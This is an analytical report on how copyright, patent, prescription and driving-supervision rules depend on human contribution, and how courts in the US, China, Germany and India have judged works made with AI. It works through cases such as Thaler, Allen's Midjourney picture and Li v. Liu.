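# Legal rules that depend on human contribution, and what happens to them as AI does more of the work

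## What the law asks of the human

Many legal rules grant a right or permission, or impose liability, only if a person did enough of the work, checked it, or was in control. These rules are called human-contribution thresholds in this report. Copyright requires a human author, and a patent requires a human inventor. A prescription requires a clinician's approval, and a car that steers itself on the highway usually still requires a driver who watches the road. Lawmakers and judges wrote most of these rules before generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, pictures, code or designs on request. For most of the rules' history, the person's part was easy to establish, but now it often isn't.

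An imaginary family doctor in Ohio needs pictures for a patient leaflet about asthma inhalers, so she types a long paragraph of instructions into an AI image generator. The picture is good, except that the child in it holds the inhaler upside down, so she redraws the hand and the inhaler herself. Before lunch she asks another AI system for a liquid version of a tablet that her youngest patients can't swallow, and it returns a full formulation, with ingredients, proportions and the order of mixing. In the afternoon she approves forty prescription renewals that a third system has drafted from patients' records. This takes her eleven minutes, or about sixteen seconds each. Then she rides home in a car that keeps its lane and its distance by itself while she supervises.

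The law treats these four acts quite differently, though they may feel the same to her because each time she accepts or fixes the machine's output.

The main American statement on copyright in the pictures is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result, at least with the technology generally available at the time. So she has no copyright in the picture as it came back, but she may well have copyright in the hand she redrew. Whether she could patent the liquid medicine depends on conception, which means forming in one's own mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) restated that test. It requires an inventor to have a particular solution,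 "not just a general goal or research plan", and asking for a liquid version of a tablet looks a lot like a general goal.

The renewals are drafts until her approval turns them into prescriptions that a pharmacist may fill. In the car she is using driver assistance that engineers call Level 2. The car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road throughout and is legally the driver.

### Supplying, approving, standing ready

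An author or inventor supplies the substance, such as the lines of the drawing or the idea of the formula. The doctor approving renewals supplies only sign-off, the approval by a licensed or responsible person that is required before anyone may act on an output. In the car, her part is to stand ready to intervene, and if the drive goes well she does nothing.

These parts happen at different times, which affects how anyone could later tell whether she played them. Supplying happens before the thing exists, so traces of it can survive in the thing, like the redrawn hand. Approving happens in an instant, after the draft and before it takes effect. The record shows that she approved but little about how well she did it, since a click looks the same after sixteen seconds of thought as after ten minutes. Standing ready lasts the whole ride, and how well she does it shows only when something goes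 wrong, which is rare.

People move from one role to another without noticing. Somebody who asks an AI for thirty pictures and keeps the best one may feel like an author, but has mostly approved a picture. US plant patent law draws this line unusually sharply. The USPTO notes that to patent a new plant, the inventor must have contributed to creating it, and that recognizing the plant as unique and then propagating it is not enough. In offices, people are moving from supplying work towards approving it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude diagnoses, repairs and tests a broken pipeline, then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix, so the engineer contributes only the approval.

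Some rules that mention a person do not set a threshold for how much that person must contribute. A duty to disclose that AI helped write something does not make any right depend on how much a person did. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product whether or not anyone at the company was careless. Licensing rules are harder to classify because they depend on who the person is as well as on what the person did. If the doctor's receptionist had approved the forty renewals from the doctor's login, taking ten minutes over each, the approvals would have no legal effect, even though the checking was far more thorough than the doctor's.

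### What the person is there for

Three reasons for requiring a human recur across these rules: to reward and encourage people who make things, to catch errors, and to establish who is responsible for harm. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article about people whom the law places inside automated processes, divides the roles such a person might play more finely, so that regulators can choose among them deliberately.

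A rule that serves two purposes can fail at one and still serve the other. Suppose one of the forty drafts repeats a dose that last week's kidney test showed to be dangerous, and the doctor doesn't notice in her sixteen seconds. The rule has failed to catch the error because she was rubber-stamping, that is, signing off without examining the matter enough to catch an error. But it is still clear who is accountable. The patient has someone to complain to and to sue, the medical board can suspend the doctor's licence, and she probably has an insurer.

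*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) casts doubt on the value of holding a person responsible for work they no longer check. It classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail and traces many of the failures to technical design decisions outside the person's control, so that the person can end up as a scapegoat. It also argues that UK and EU law focuses on certain set-ups that may not achieve what lawmakers want.

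The warning is fair, but it applies more to some purposes of holding people responsible for harm than to others. Compensation can still work, because the patient has someone to claim against whether or not the doctor chose the queue of forty. Deterrence works only if the doctor could have acted differently, perhaps by refusing to clear forty renewals in eleven minutes. If the clinic set the pace and would have replaced her for refusing, blaming her doesn't deter anyone who could have changed it.

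On catching errors, Crootof and colleagues object to an approach that engineers nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer lists the strengths of each, assigns tasks accordingly, and expects the combination to have the strengths of both. But a hurried doctor and a fluent drafting system may combine their weaknesses instead. They propose regulating the person and the machine as one system. For the renewals, that could mean rules about how many drafts one doctor receives in an hour and whether the kidney test appears on the same screen as the draft.

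The purpose of rewarding and encouraging people is less clear, because it can mean encouraging more works or encouraging people to create them. The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments on AI, and about half addressed whether AI output can have copyright. The vast majority of those commenters agreed that existing law does not protect material made wholly by AI. Some still argued that protecting AI-generated material would benefit the public by encouraging more works, while others feared that a flood of such material would weaken people's incentives to create.

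That disagreement is largely about whether the aim is to get more pictures or to keep people drawing. The human threshold hinders the first aim. Withholding copyright from machine-made pictures helps the second a little, because a publisher who wants an image that rivals can't copy still has a reason to hire an illustrator. The doctor's leaflet would have been written with or without copyright, since doctors don't write leaflets for the royalties.

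Patent law also uses inventors' names to link related applications, a clerical purpose that has little to do with reward. A US patent application that relies on the date of an earlier foreign application must share at least one human inventor with it. The USPTO therefore won't accept a priority claim based on a foreign filing that names an AI tool as the sole inventor. If the law stopped requiring a human inventor, it would need another way to link the two filings.

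### All or nothing, or by shares

If the doctor lists the AI system as her co-inventor, out of honesty, the guidance tells examiners to reject every claim in the application. If she lists only herself, the Office generally presumes that she is the true inventor, and examiners don't weigh her contribution against the AI's. The Office's 2024 guidance came close to requiring that comparison. It borrowed a test from cases about human co-inventors, under which a person's contribution must be "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the full invention. The Office withdrew that approach in November 2025, reasoning that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a co-inventor.

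Copyright divides the work instead. The doctor owns the parts of the picture she contributed, and anyone may copy the rest. Courts usually divide fault after a crash too. In most US states a court can split responsibility between a driver and a carmaker by percentage, but often an injured driver whose share passes a set limit recovers nothing. In Ohio that limit is half. Virginia keeps the older rule that almost any fault on the driver's part bars the claim. Prescriptions involve both all-or-nothing and divided rules. The pharmacist needs to know only whether the prescription was approved, but a lawsuit over a bad dose could spread the blame among the doctor, the clinic and the software company.

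As the machine's part grows, people will respond differently to these rules. Under a rule that divides, the doctor's share shrinks gradually. Under an all-or-nothing rule, she loses nothing until she loses everything, so she has a strong reason to keep quiet about the machine and claim she contributed enough. This is gaming, which means arranging or claiming a human contribution that satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. The presumption in favour of the named inventor makes gaming easy. Rules that divide can be hard to apply, because somebody has to work out the shares and few people keep notes on which lines of a drawing they made.

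### How a thing was made, or how well it works

Authorship and inventorship depend on how a thing came about. Two identical pictures of an inhaler differ in legal status if one was drawn by hand and the other generated by AI. The liquid medicine is subject both to rules about its origin and to rules about the product itself. Whether it can be patented depends partly on who conceived the formula, alongside requirements such as novelty. To approve it as a medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration examines evidence that it is safe and effective, and that evidence would count the same wherever the formula came from.

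Sign-off and supervised driving fall between rules about how work is done and rules about how well it is done. As written, they are about how, since they require a clinician to approve or a driver to watch. But much of the reason for them is how well, because lawmakers believed that these requirements made patients and cyclists safer. Evidence can therefore weaken the case for them. If somebody showed that renewals were just as safe without the doctor's sixteen seconds, her approval could no longer be justified as a way to catch errors, and the only remaining reason for it would be to settle who answers for harm. Authorship is not open to evidence in this way, because no measurement of picture quality could show that an image generator was an author.

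AI systems now complete a good share of long tasks alone. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, without human intervention. The Rundown AI adds that changes in which tasks staff delegated may explain some of the rise since March. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real paid freelance projects that a system completes to a professional's standard. The best score was 2.5% when the index came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 41.3%, according to the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. AI systems do less well at work that calls for judgement. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had models design new evaluations, its staff found none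 of the evaluations useful, though the newest models came much closer than those of a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These tasks are quite different from renewing a prescription or holding a lane, which are narrower jobs. When a system does those jobs correctly almost every time, the person gets very little practice at noticing its mistakes.

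## Creative control: who is the author in US copyright law

In 1882 the photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company printed copies of it without his permission. When Sarony sued, the company argued that a photograph only records whatever stands in front of the lens, so it has no author and Congress has no power to protect it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). It defined an author as the person to whom a thing "owes its origin", and noted that before exposing the plate Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

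The Court left open whether an ordinary photograph that involved no such choices has an author, and later courts settled that question in photographers' favor. For AI pictures, the Court's method matters more than its result. It asked which features of the portrait came from the photographer and which came from the camera. Under its creative control test for AI, the Copyright Office asks nearly the same question, whether a person determined the expressive elements of the work.

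"Expressive" is there because copyright protects the particular form somebody gives an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone may draw a child using an inhaler, as long as they don't copy the doctor's drawing. The form needs very little creativity to qualify. In *Feist* (1991) the Supreme Court held that an alphabetical telephone directory has no copyright because listing names in order takes no creativity at all, but it added that "even a slight amount" would have been enough. It also held that hard work does not count toward copyright. People who want copyright in AI pictures quote *Feist* to show how little creativity is required, while the Office quotes it to show that hard work doesn't count.

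US courts heard cases about non-human creators long before they heard cases about image generators. Government lawyers collected the earlier cases in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit described below. In 2011 a federal appeals court refused copyright to a wildflower garden because its form came from nature. In 2018 another rejected a suit brought in the name of a monkey that had photographed itself.

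*Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997) is closer to prompting. It concerned a book made from the answers people had collected by putting questions to what they believed were celestial beings. The court said that copyright wasn't meant to protect the creations of divine beings, but it found enough human authorship for a copyright in the arrangement of the answers, because the believers' choice and wording of the questions had shaped that arrangement.

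The Copyright Office had been thinking about computers since 1965, when its head, the Register of Copyrights, asked in the annual report whether the computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" or whether a machine had conceived and executed the work. The question is roughly the same today.

### What *Thaler* decided

Computer scientist Stephen Thaler wanted the law to accept a machine as an author. His AI system, the Creativity Machine, generated a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to Patently-O's *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* (2026), Thaler named the machine as the sole author in his copyright application and stated that it had created the work autonomously, with no human creative contribution.

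The Office refused to register the picture, and Thaler sued. The trial judge, whose opinion is reprinted in CALI's open casebook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, described the sole issue as whether a work generated "absent human involvement" should have copyright. The judge said no, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, relying on the wording of the Copyright Act. Under the Act, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and an application must give the author's nationality or domicile. The appeals court reasoned that these provisions make sense only if the author is a human being, so a human must author the work "in the first instance".

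Thaler argued during the lawsuit that he himself was the author because he had built and operated the machine. The appeals court didn't consider the argument, because he had repeatedly told the Copyright Office that no human had authored the picture and had waived the point. Its ruling therefore doesn't address people who write prompts, choose among results or edit them. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* makes this point about works that list a human author.

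The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, but that doesn't mean it endorsed the lower court's ruling. The government's brief had made it easy for the justices to decline. It relied on the text and structure of the Act and, as Patently-O noted, made no policy arguments about innovation or the economy.

In practice, *Thaler* will apply to very few people, because anyone who wants to own the copyright in a machine-made picture can name themselves as the author. The dispute is then about how much they did. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) describes the open question as the extent to which a person can get copyright in a work they generated using AI.

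### The Office's test, and two works that it fits

In January 2025, two months before the appeals court ruled, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that Congress didn't need to change the law and that examiners should look at each work separately. In its view, a person who uses AI to assist with their own work keeps the copyright they would have had without it. When the AI generates material, the person holds copyright only in what they contributed, and the Office recognizes several ways of contributing.

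The person's own work may be visible in the output. If the doctor had uploaded a pencil sketch of the child and the system had coloured it in, the surviving lines would be hers. She may select and arrange generated material creatively, for instance by laying out a dozen pictures with her own captions. She may also alter the output afterwards, as she did when she redrew the hand.

The Copyright Office doesn't count prompting alone as authorship because the user only accepts what the system makes of a request, however often they rewrite it. *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, from The Illusion of More, quotes the Office's term for this, "authorship by adoption", and explains it as roughly like claiming copyright in something one has found.

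*Zarya of the Dawn* shows how the test applies to a whole book, although the decision came first, in February 2023. Kristina Kashtanova made the comic's pictures with Midjourney, an image generator, using what Kashtanova described as "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office had registered the comic before it learned this. It then replaced the registration with a narrower one, which covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected the pictures and arranged them with the text, but not the pictures themselves. Kashtanova had also retouched some of the pictures. The Office accepted that such edits could be protected, but found a change to the heroine's lips too slight. Copyright therefore doesn't stop a stranger from printing a single Midjourney picture from the comic on a T-shirt, but it does stop them from reprinting the whole comic.

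*A Single Piece of American Cheese* is a single picture that fared better than any individual picture in *Zarya*. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-software company Invoke, started with a generated image and changed it by inpainting. About 35 times, he marked a region, prompted for that region only, and chose among the results, while the rest of the picture stayed as it was. The Office first refused to register the picture. In January 2025, after seeing a time-lapse recording of the process, it registered the picture for the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI material. Keirsey's copyright doesn't cover the individual generated pieces.

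Keirsey thus won protection for arranging AI material within one image, as Kashtanova had for arranging it across pages. The Office had counted hundreds of registrations for works containing AI material by January 2025, and its lawyers put the number in the thousands a year later. These registrations cover only the human contribution, and some may cover very little.

### Six hundred and twenty-four prompts

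Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (Allen, 2024) describes how he made it. He pictured women in Victorian dresses and space helmets, singing opera in a grand theatre with a large round window onto the world outside. He typed a prompt into Midjourney, waited about a minute for four pictures, and spent five to fifteen minutes working out which of his instructions the pictures reflected. Then he rewrote the prompt and tried again, at least 624 times.

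Allen put the total at about 114 hours. He compared himself to a film director whose cameraman keeps getting the shot wrong, and pointed out that the record for takes of a single scene with dialogue is 148. Once he had a picture he liked, he enlarged it with software and edited it in Photoshop. He says he added elements at this stage. The Office's lawyers call the changes modest, and say the figures, poses, composition and lighting in the final work are nearly identical to those in the Midjourney image.

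Allen's application, in September 2022, named him as the sole author and didn't mention AI. The Office knew from press coverage that he had used Midjourney, and the examiner asked to see his prompts. Allen refused, saying that disclosing them might be like explaining a magic trick. Instead, he listed what they covered, including subject, tone, colours, composition and era. The examiner offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image, under a disclosure duty that a later section covers. Allen declined. The Office refused him registration three times between December 2022 and September 2023, and he sued a year later. He complained that people were selling copies in the meantime. One man in Australia had put the whole picture into a work of his own and said this wasn't theft because Allen had never had any rights in it.

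Allen asked the court for judgment in August 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he argues that *Feist* requires little creativity, and that prompting more than 600 times towards a picture he already had in mind, which then won a competition, must meet that standard. He adds that Sarony used a machine and human assistants and was still the author, and that artists have always made use of accidents. He also says that by asking how he made the picture, the Office is policing artists' methods, which the Supreme Court has refused to do. Bishop (2026) made a similar argument in a brief to the Supreme Court in *Thaler*, accepting that human creativity is essential but arguing that "the tiniest amount will suffice", whatever the tool.

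The U.S. Copyright Office answered in January 2026 that much of this is irrelevant. It had found that most of the picture's creativity wasn't Allen's, not that the picture was uncreative. It agreed that using a machine doesn't disqualify anyone and that an author needn't make the work with their own hands. It also said Allen could probably have gotten a registration if he had given up his claim to the Midjourney image.

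That last point lets the judge decide the case without settling much about prompts. Allen argued that "at least some" of the work reflects his creative decisions, but even if he is right, he applied to register all of it. His best reply is that photographers register whole photographs without disclaiming the sky. But anyone can see that a photographer didn't make the sky, whereas nobody could tell from Allen's picture what came from Midjourney. The Office says this is partly why it needed the disclaimer.

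The parties also dispute how closely the judge may review the Office's decision. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal courts decide questions of law, including the meaning of unclear statutes, without deferring to agencies, but they still generally defer to an agency's findings of fact. Battat (2026) argues that the Office's influence therefore depends on whether authorship is a question of fact, law or a mixture. The Office says it applied settled law to the facts, which would mean a deferential review. Allen wants the court to review the decision without deference. The Office says that even if he wins, the court could only send the application back for another decision.

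McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported that the case was still undecided on 7 July, and no ruling had appeared by early December.

### Are prompts only ideas?

The Office's argument against Allen can be set out in four lines:

1. Prompts convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.
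2. The system determines how those ideas look in the picture.
3. The user can't predict what a prompt will produce.
4. So the user isn't the author of the picture.

The Office bases its claim that prompts convey only ideas mostly on an analogy with commissioned art. A collector who tells a painter what to paint, looks at several attempts and accepts one is not the author of the painting. In 1989 an appeals court likewise held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the code. In 1990 another appeals court held that a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was not an author of the drawings.

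But instructions can contain expression if they leave the other party nothing creative to decide. In *Andrien* (1991), a man had assembled a set of maps and directed a print shop in detail as it combined them. He could be the author because the printer merely carried out his design. The line between an idea and its expression is therefore a matter of degree. Sarony also instructed somebody else, since he got the look on Wilde's face partly by suggesting it.

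We can't know where Allen's prompts fell on this scale, because he wouldn't show them. That was a serious mistake, since he wanted to prove that he had specified the picture. The Office relies instead on examples of other people's prompts, such as "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve quite different green owls. That example is strong evidence about three-word prompts, but weaker evidence about the prompts Allen was writing by his six-hundredth attempt.

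The commission cases also differ from Allen's because another human had made the work in each of them, so the court was choosing between two people. Midjourney can't be an author, so nobody else has a rival claim to authorship, and one could argue that Allen should be the author by default. I find this argument weak, and the older cases also weigh against it.

Chapman Kelley lost his case even though he designed, planted and tended the wildflower garden and no one else had a claim to it, which shows that a work can have no author under US copyright law.

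The comparison with a camera gives Allen at most a partial answer to the claim that the system determines how the picture looks. A camera records every leaf on a tree, and the photographer decides on hardly any of them, but courts protect only what the photographer did decide. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), a photographer had taken a picture of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church, and a film company staged a similar one. The court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, or the church against a bright blue sky. Applied to Allen, this approach would protect whichever features he determined and leave the rest free to copy. The Office accepts this approach but denies that he determined any features by prompting.

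Its evidence comes largely from Midjourney's instructions to users, where the company warns that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake, and that anything the user leaves out "will be randomized". A longer prompt from the *Zarya* file described an elderly woman, as a hologram, inside a Star Trek spaceship, but the picture showed a generic science-fiction room and a woman who wasn't elderly. This is good evidence that Midjourney followed instructions badly in 2022. The Office adds that nothing suggests the first 623 prompts affected how the software processed the 624th. That may be true, but Allen says he used each round to learn which words worked and where to put them, so the earlier prompts affected what he wrote in the last one.

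Artists often can't predict their results. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, a 1951 case about engravings, an appeals court remarked that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, he could adopt the accident as his own. The Office replies that the remark wasn't necessary to the decision, and that the slip would still be the engraver's. In 2025 it gave a similar answer about Jackson Pollock, who couldn't predict exactly where each drip of paint would land. Pollock chose the colours and the layers and moved his own arm, and the Office said that control matters rather than predictability.

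Lee, in *Prompting Progress*, objects that nothing in the Constitution, the Copyright Act or the Supreme Court's decisions requires an author to predict the final work or avoid randomness. He is right to object to such a requirement, but the Office's lawyers now concede that randomness does not in itself bar copyright. They use randomness as evidence of how much of the picture came from somewhere other than the user. The third line of the argument is therefore evidence for the second, and that evidence will change if the software changes.

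The number of prompts plays no part in this analysis, which does not help Allen but may help the Indonesian creator of Tung Tung Sahur, an AI-generated cartoon character in the form of a wooden drum with a face, arms and legs. The creator made it in 15 minutes with seven prompts, according to NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026). A company whose game uses the character sued in November 2025, arguing that nobody owns it. GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur* reports that Mementum Lab, the French company that represents the creator, filed a counterclaim in April 2026. Mementum Lab's lawyer, Steve Stein, told Brumfiel (2026) that a picture he drew in thirty seconds could have copyright.

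Stein is right that a drawing made in thirty seconds can have copyright. Under *Feist*, effort doesn't count, so seven prompts are no worse than 624. But his drawing would have copyright because he drew every line himself. He still has to show that the creator determined what the character looks like. The creator's idea of a Ramadan drum that wakes people before dawn is a good one, but copyright doesn't protect ideas.

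### If the system did exactly what it was told

The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to "current generally available technology", and its lawyers have since limited it further. A footnote in the brief against Allen sets aside newer models that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. Those models were released in early 2025, at about the time the Office published its conclusion. Anyone who cites that conclusion against a picture made in 2026 has to show that it still applies to the software used.

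Suppose the doctor uses a system that follows her instructions faithfully. She asks for a girl of about seven on the left, turned towards a window, with the inhaler upright in her right hand, her mother's hand on her shoulder and the morning light behind them, and all of it appears. She is in a far better position than Allen, whose software ignored some of his instructions. But she didn't describe the girl's face, the folds in the curtain or the mother's ring, so the system had to fill them in. Even a system that follows every instruction has to do this, because no practical description of a picture covers everything in it.

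The Office makes this point against Allen, saying that however detailed his prompt was, it must have left out major elements. If that were enough to rule out any authorship, it would also rule out authorship of photographs, because photographers leave nearly everything unspecified too. Authorship depends on whether the features the prompter did include are specific enough to count as expression.

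One way to find out would be to run her description many times and see what stays the same. The twelve owl pitchers share only the idea of a green ceramic pitcher in the shape of an owl. Her pictures would share a pose, a grouping of figures and a direction of light, which is close to what Sarony contributed. But if the system gives nearly every mother brown hair, brown hair will recur in all her pictures even though it didn't come from her. So she would also need to see what the system produces when she leaves a phrase out, and count only the features that her words changed.

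Under this approach, her copyright would cover the pose and the grouping, and perhaps the light, but not the face or the curtain. Lawyers call such a copyright thin. It would stop a rival clinic from copying her arrangement closely, but it wouldn't stop anyone from reusing the girl's face in a different scene.

The Office could still disagree. Its brief says that an author must "conceive and execute" the expressive elements. If that means the person must do the executing, a prompter can never be an author, however good the software gets, because the machine always does the drawing. But the brief also accepts that an author needn't physically create the work. The two positions are consistent only in cases like *Andrien*, where the printer added nothing of substance. An image generator always adds something, so on a strict reading the doctor gets no copyright in the picture, even if her instructions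 are exact and the system follows them perfectly.

The strict reading is hard to reconcile with the Office's own practice. Keirsey didn't draw any part of *American Cheese* either. He prompted for one region at a time and kept what he liked, and the Office registered the resulting arrangement as his. Suppose the doctor tells her system to lower the inhaler, then to turn the girl's head, then to move the mother closer, and each time the system changes only that. She is doing what Keirsey did, except that she identifies what to change in words instead of marking a region. After thirty-five such corrections she would have a strong claim to the arrangement under the Office's existing practice, though no court has yet ruled on a similar claim.

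## Other countries' tests for the same picture

In February 2023 a user called Li in the court papers made a portrait of a young woman at dusk with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li posted it on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu and tagged it as AI art. Four days later a blogger called Liu used it, without the network's watermark, to illustrate a love poem, and Li sued. Li's portrait makes a better test case than Allen's picture because Li's prompts and settings are on record, whereas Allen kept his prompts secret. Courts and officials in China, Germany and India have now judged pictures made with AI, and they applied quite different tests.

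### Li's portrait

The Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) records how Li made the picture. Li downloaded two models that other people had trained, one for realistic Asian faces and one for women in traditional Chinese dress. Li then typed a list of what the picture should contain, including reddish-brown plaits, film grain and golden-hour light, and a much longer list of what it shouldn't, such as cartoons and missing fingers. Li had copied nearly all of the second list from an online forum. Li then set the height, the number of processing steps and how closely the system should follow the words, and got a first picture.

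Li then made three changes. The first gave the traditional-dress model less weight. The second changed the seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which a picture starts, by one. The third added nine more phrases, such as "shy" and "masterpiece". Li published the fourth picture.

Chinese law protects an "intellectual achievement" if it is original. The judges found intellectual input in how Li designed the figure, chose and ordered the prompts, adjusted the settings and picked a result. Originality also required personal expression. They accepted that the model drew essentially all the lines and colours, but held that the prompts, settings and rounds of correction reflected Li's own taste. They would not have protected a picture that anyone would get by following a formula. Li persuaded them that this picture was different by changing single prompts and settings at the trial and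 getting different pictures.

Liu had to apologise publicly and pay 500 yuan, about $70, the least the statute allows. Liu had argued that AI pictures are nearly worthless, and had submitted an advertisement offering more than 12,000 of them for 9.9 yuan.

The judges excluded "mechanical" work and credited Li with a series of choices, so the ruling doesn't reward effort alone. Some of those choices were weak. Changing the seed by one has an effect nobody can foresee, so it amounts to generating another image at random and deciding whether to keep it. The judges noted that Li had copied most of the list of unwanted features from a forum, but didn't return to this when they weighed Li's contribution.

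The judges also considered the comparison with commissioned art that the US Copyright Office relies on, and drew the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that a commissioned painter has a will of their own and puts their own judgement into the painting, whereas an AI model has no free will and is not a legal person, so the only candidate for authorship is the person using the tool. This doesn't establish that Li contributed enough to be an author, so the ruling also depends on the finding about Li's choices.

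The judgment took effect, and *China's First AI-Generated Picture Copyright Infringement Case* (Lim and Zhao, 2025) describes it as a reference for similar cases. The Changshu People's Court also protected an AI-generated image, in what SCL calls China's second case of this kind. But a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, which Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reads as a sign that other Chinese courts may move closer to the American position.

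The Beijing Internet Court has become more demanding about evidence. In a later case described by the law firm Linklaters, the claimant lost because they had no original records of how an AI image was made, only re-creations produced during the lawsuit. Li's main evidence had also been a re-creation, but Li could reproduce the process step by step, and Liu didn't claim any part in making the picture. In the later case, the defendant said both sides had worked on the prompts, which made the missing records matter more.

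In November 2025, a Shanghai court considered whether prompts themselves have copyright. The claimant had written six sets of Midjourney prompts asking for jellyfish, koi and mushrooms in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha, laid out like pages from a biological encyclopedia. According to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026), the court held that the prompts had no copyright. That is compatible with *Li v. Liu*, because a picture can contain expression that a list of keywords lacks. But it makes Li's position harder to defend. If a prompt conveys only ideas, Li's claim to the expression in the picture has to rest on Li's other contributions, which were some settings and a choice among four results.

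### Three logos in Munich

In the European Union, the Court of Justice decides what counts as a work for all member states. To qualify, it must reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices. If technical considerations or rules left no room for such choices, there is no copyright.

In December 2025 the Court applied this to furniture in two disputes, summarised in the CJEU's *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025). The judges had to decide how far to look into the designer's intentions and creative process, rather than at what anyone can perceive in the finished object. According to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement*, they held that the intentions and process are neither necessary nor decisive, and that the possibility of somebody else creating something similar is no reason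 to refuse protection.

The first German case to apply the test to prompted logos arose between two acquaintances who had argued about whether AI output can have copyright. One of them put three AI-generated logos on his website and warned the other that using them would lead to a lawsuit, but the other used them anyway. The Munich Local Court suspected that the two partly wanted a legal opinion, but it couldn't show that this was their only aim, so it decided the case (AG München, *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen*, 2026).

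The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who chips away at the stone and checks each stage against the statue in his mind. The court accepted that prompting could in principle make somebody an author, even if the person shapes the result step by step. But the creative elements in the prompts have to dominate the output, so that it is, as a whole, the person's own creation. Picking one result from several isn't enough. Time, care and a paid subscription to the AI system don't count either, because diligence isn't a basis for copyright.

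All three logos failed the test. For the first, a laptop with a law book floating in front of it, the claimant had written two lines asking for something "simple but unusual". For the second, an envelope in front of a building with columns, he had written and tested a 1,700-character prompt. In much of it, he asked the system to be creative for him. He requested an "original, abstract logo" in navy blue and left the system to choose any other suitable colours. The judge saw no difference between this and a written brief to a human designer.

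The third logo, a handshake combined with a ringing bell, is the closest to Li's portrait. The claimant chose one of four drafts and then corrected it repeatedly. He asked for darker skin on the hand in the suit sleeve and lighter skin on the other, to represent diversity, as well as a more artistic bell and more delicate hands. The judge treated some of these steps as fixing the AI's mistakes and others as open-ended requests. The specific requests had only a slight influence on features that the AI had already shaped.

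The Beijing court had treated the same kind of step-by-step correction as evidence of personal taste. Li's portrait would probably be denied copyright in Munich, because "masterpiece" and "best quality" leave as much to the system as a request for a more artistic bell. Li's prompts for plaits and evening light are more specific, but so was the instruction about skin colour. A Czech court also refused copyright in an AI-generated image, according to Bird & Bird's *Czech Court denies copyright Protection of AI-Generated Work in First Ever Ruling*.

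### India and the person who causes the work

Stephen Thaler also sought copyright for *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* in India, again naming an AI system, this time called DABUS, as its author. Under India's Copyright Act, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". The American act has no such rule. The UK has a similar one, which a later section covers.

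In August 2026 the Registrar of Copyrights rejected the application but held that the picture was original (Indian Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Order*, 2026). He found that it was not a copy, that nobody had fixed its composition beforehand, and that it had the minimal creativity Indian law requires. It didn't matter that the system worked by statistical pattern recognition, because how a picture is made doesn't settle whether it is commonplace.

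The Registrar then looked for the person who had caused the picture. Thaler had built and configured the system, trained it on photographs he had taken himself, chosen thesaurus entries and sentences, written descriptions linking words to images, and started the process. He used no text prompt. Thaler argued that he was an "upstream" cause and that DABUS was the immediate one, but the Registrar found no such distinction in the Act and concluded that Thaler was the author.

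Thaler could probably have registered the picture by changing the author on the form to himself. The Registrar offered him that chance, but Thaler would accept only if the register also credited DABUS as the system that generated the picture. The Registrar refused the application because it named an author who is not a legal person, and left Thaler free to apply again under his own name.

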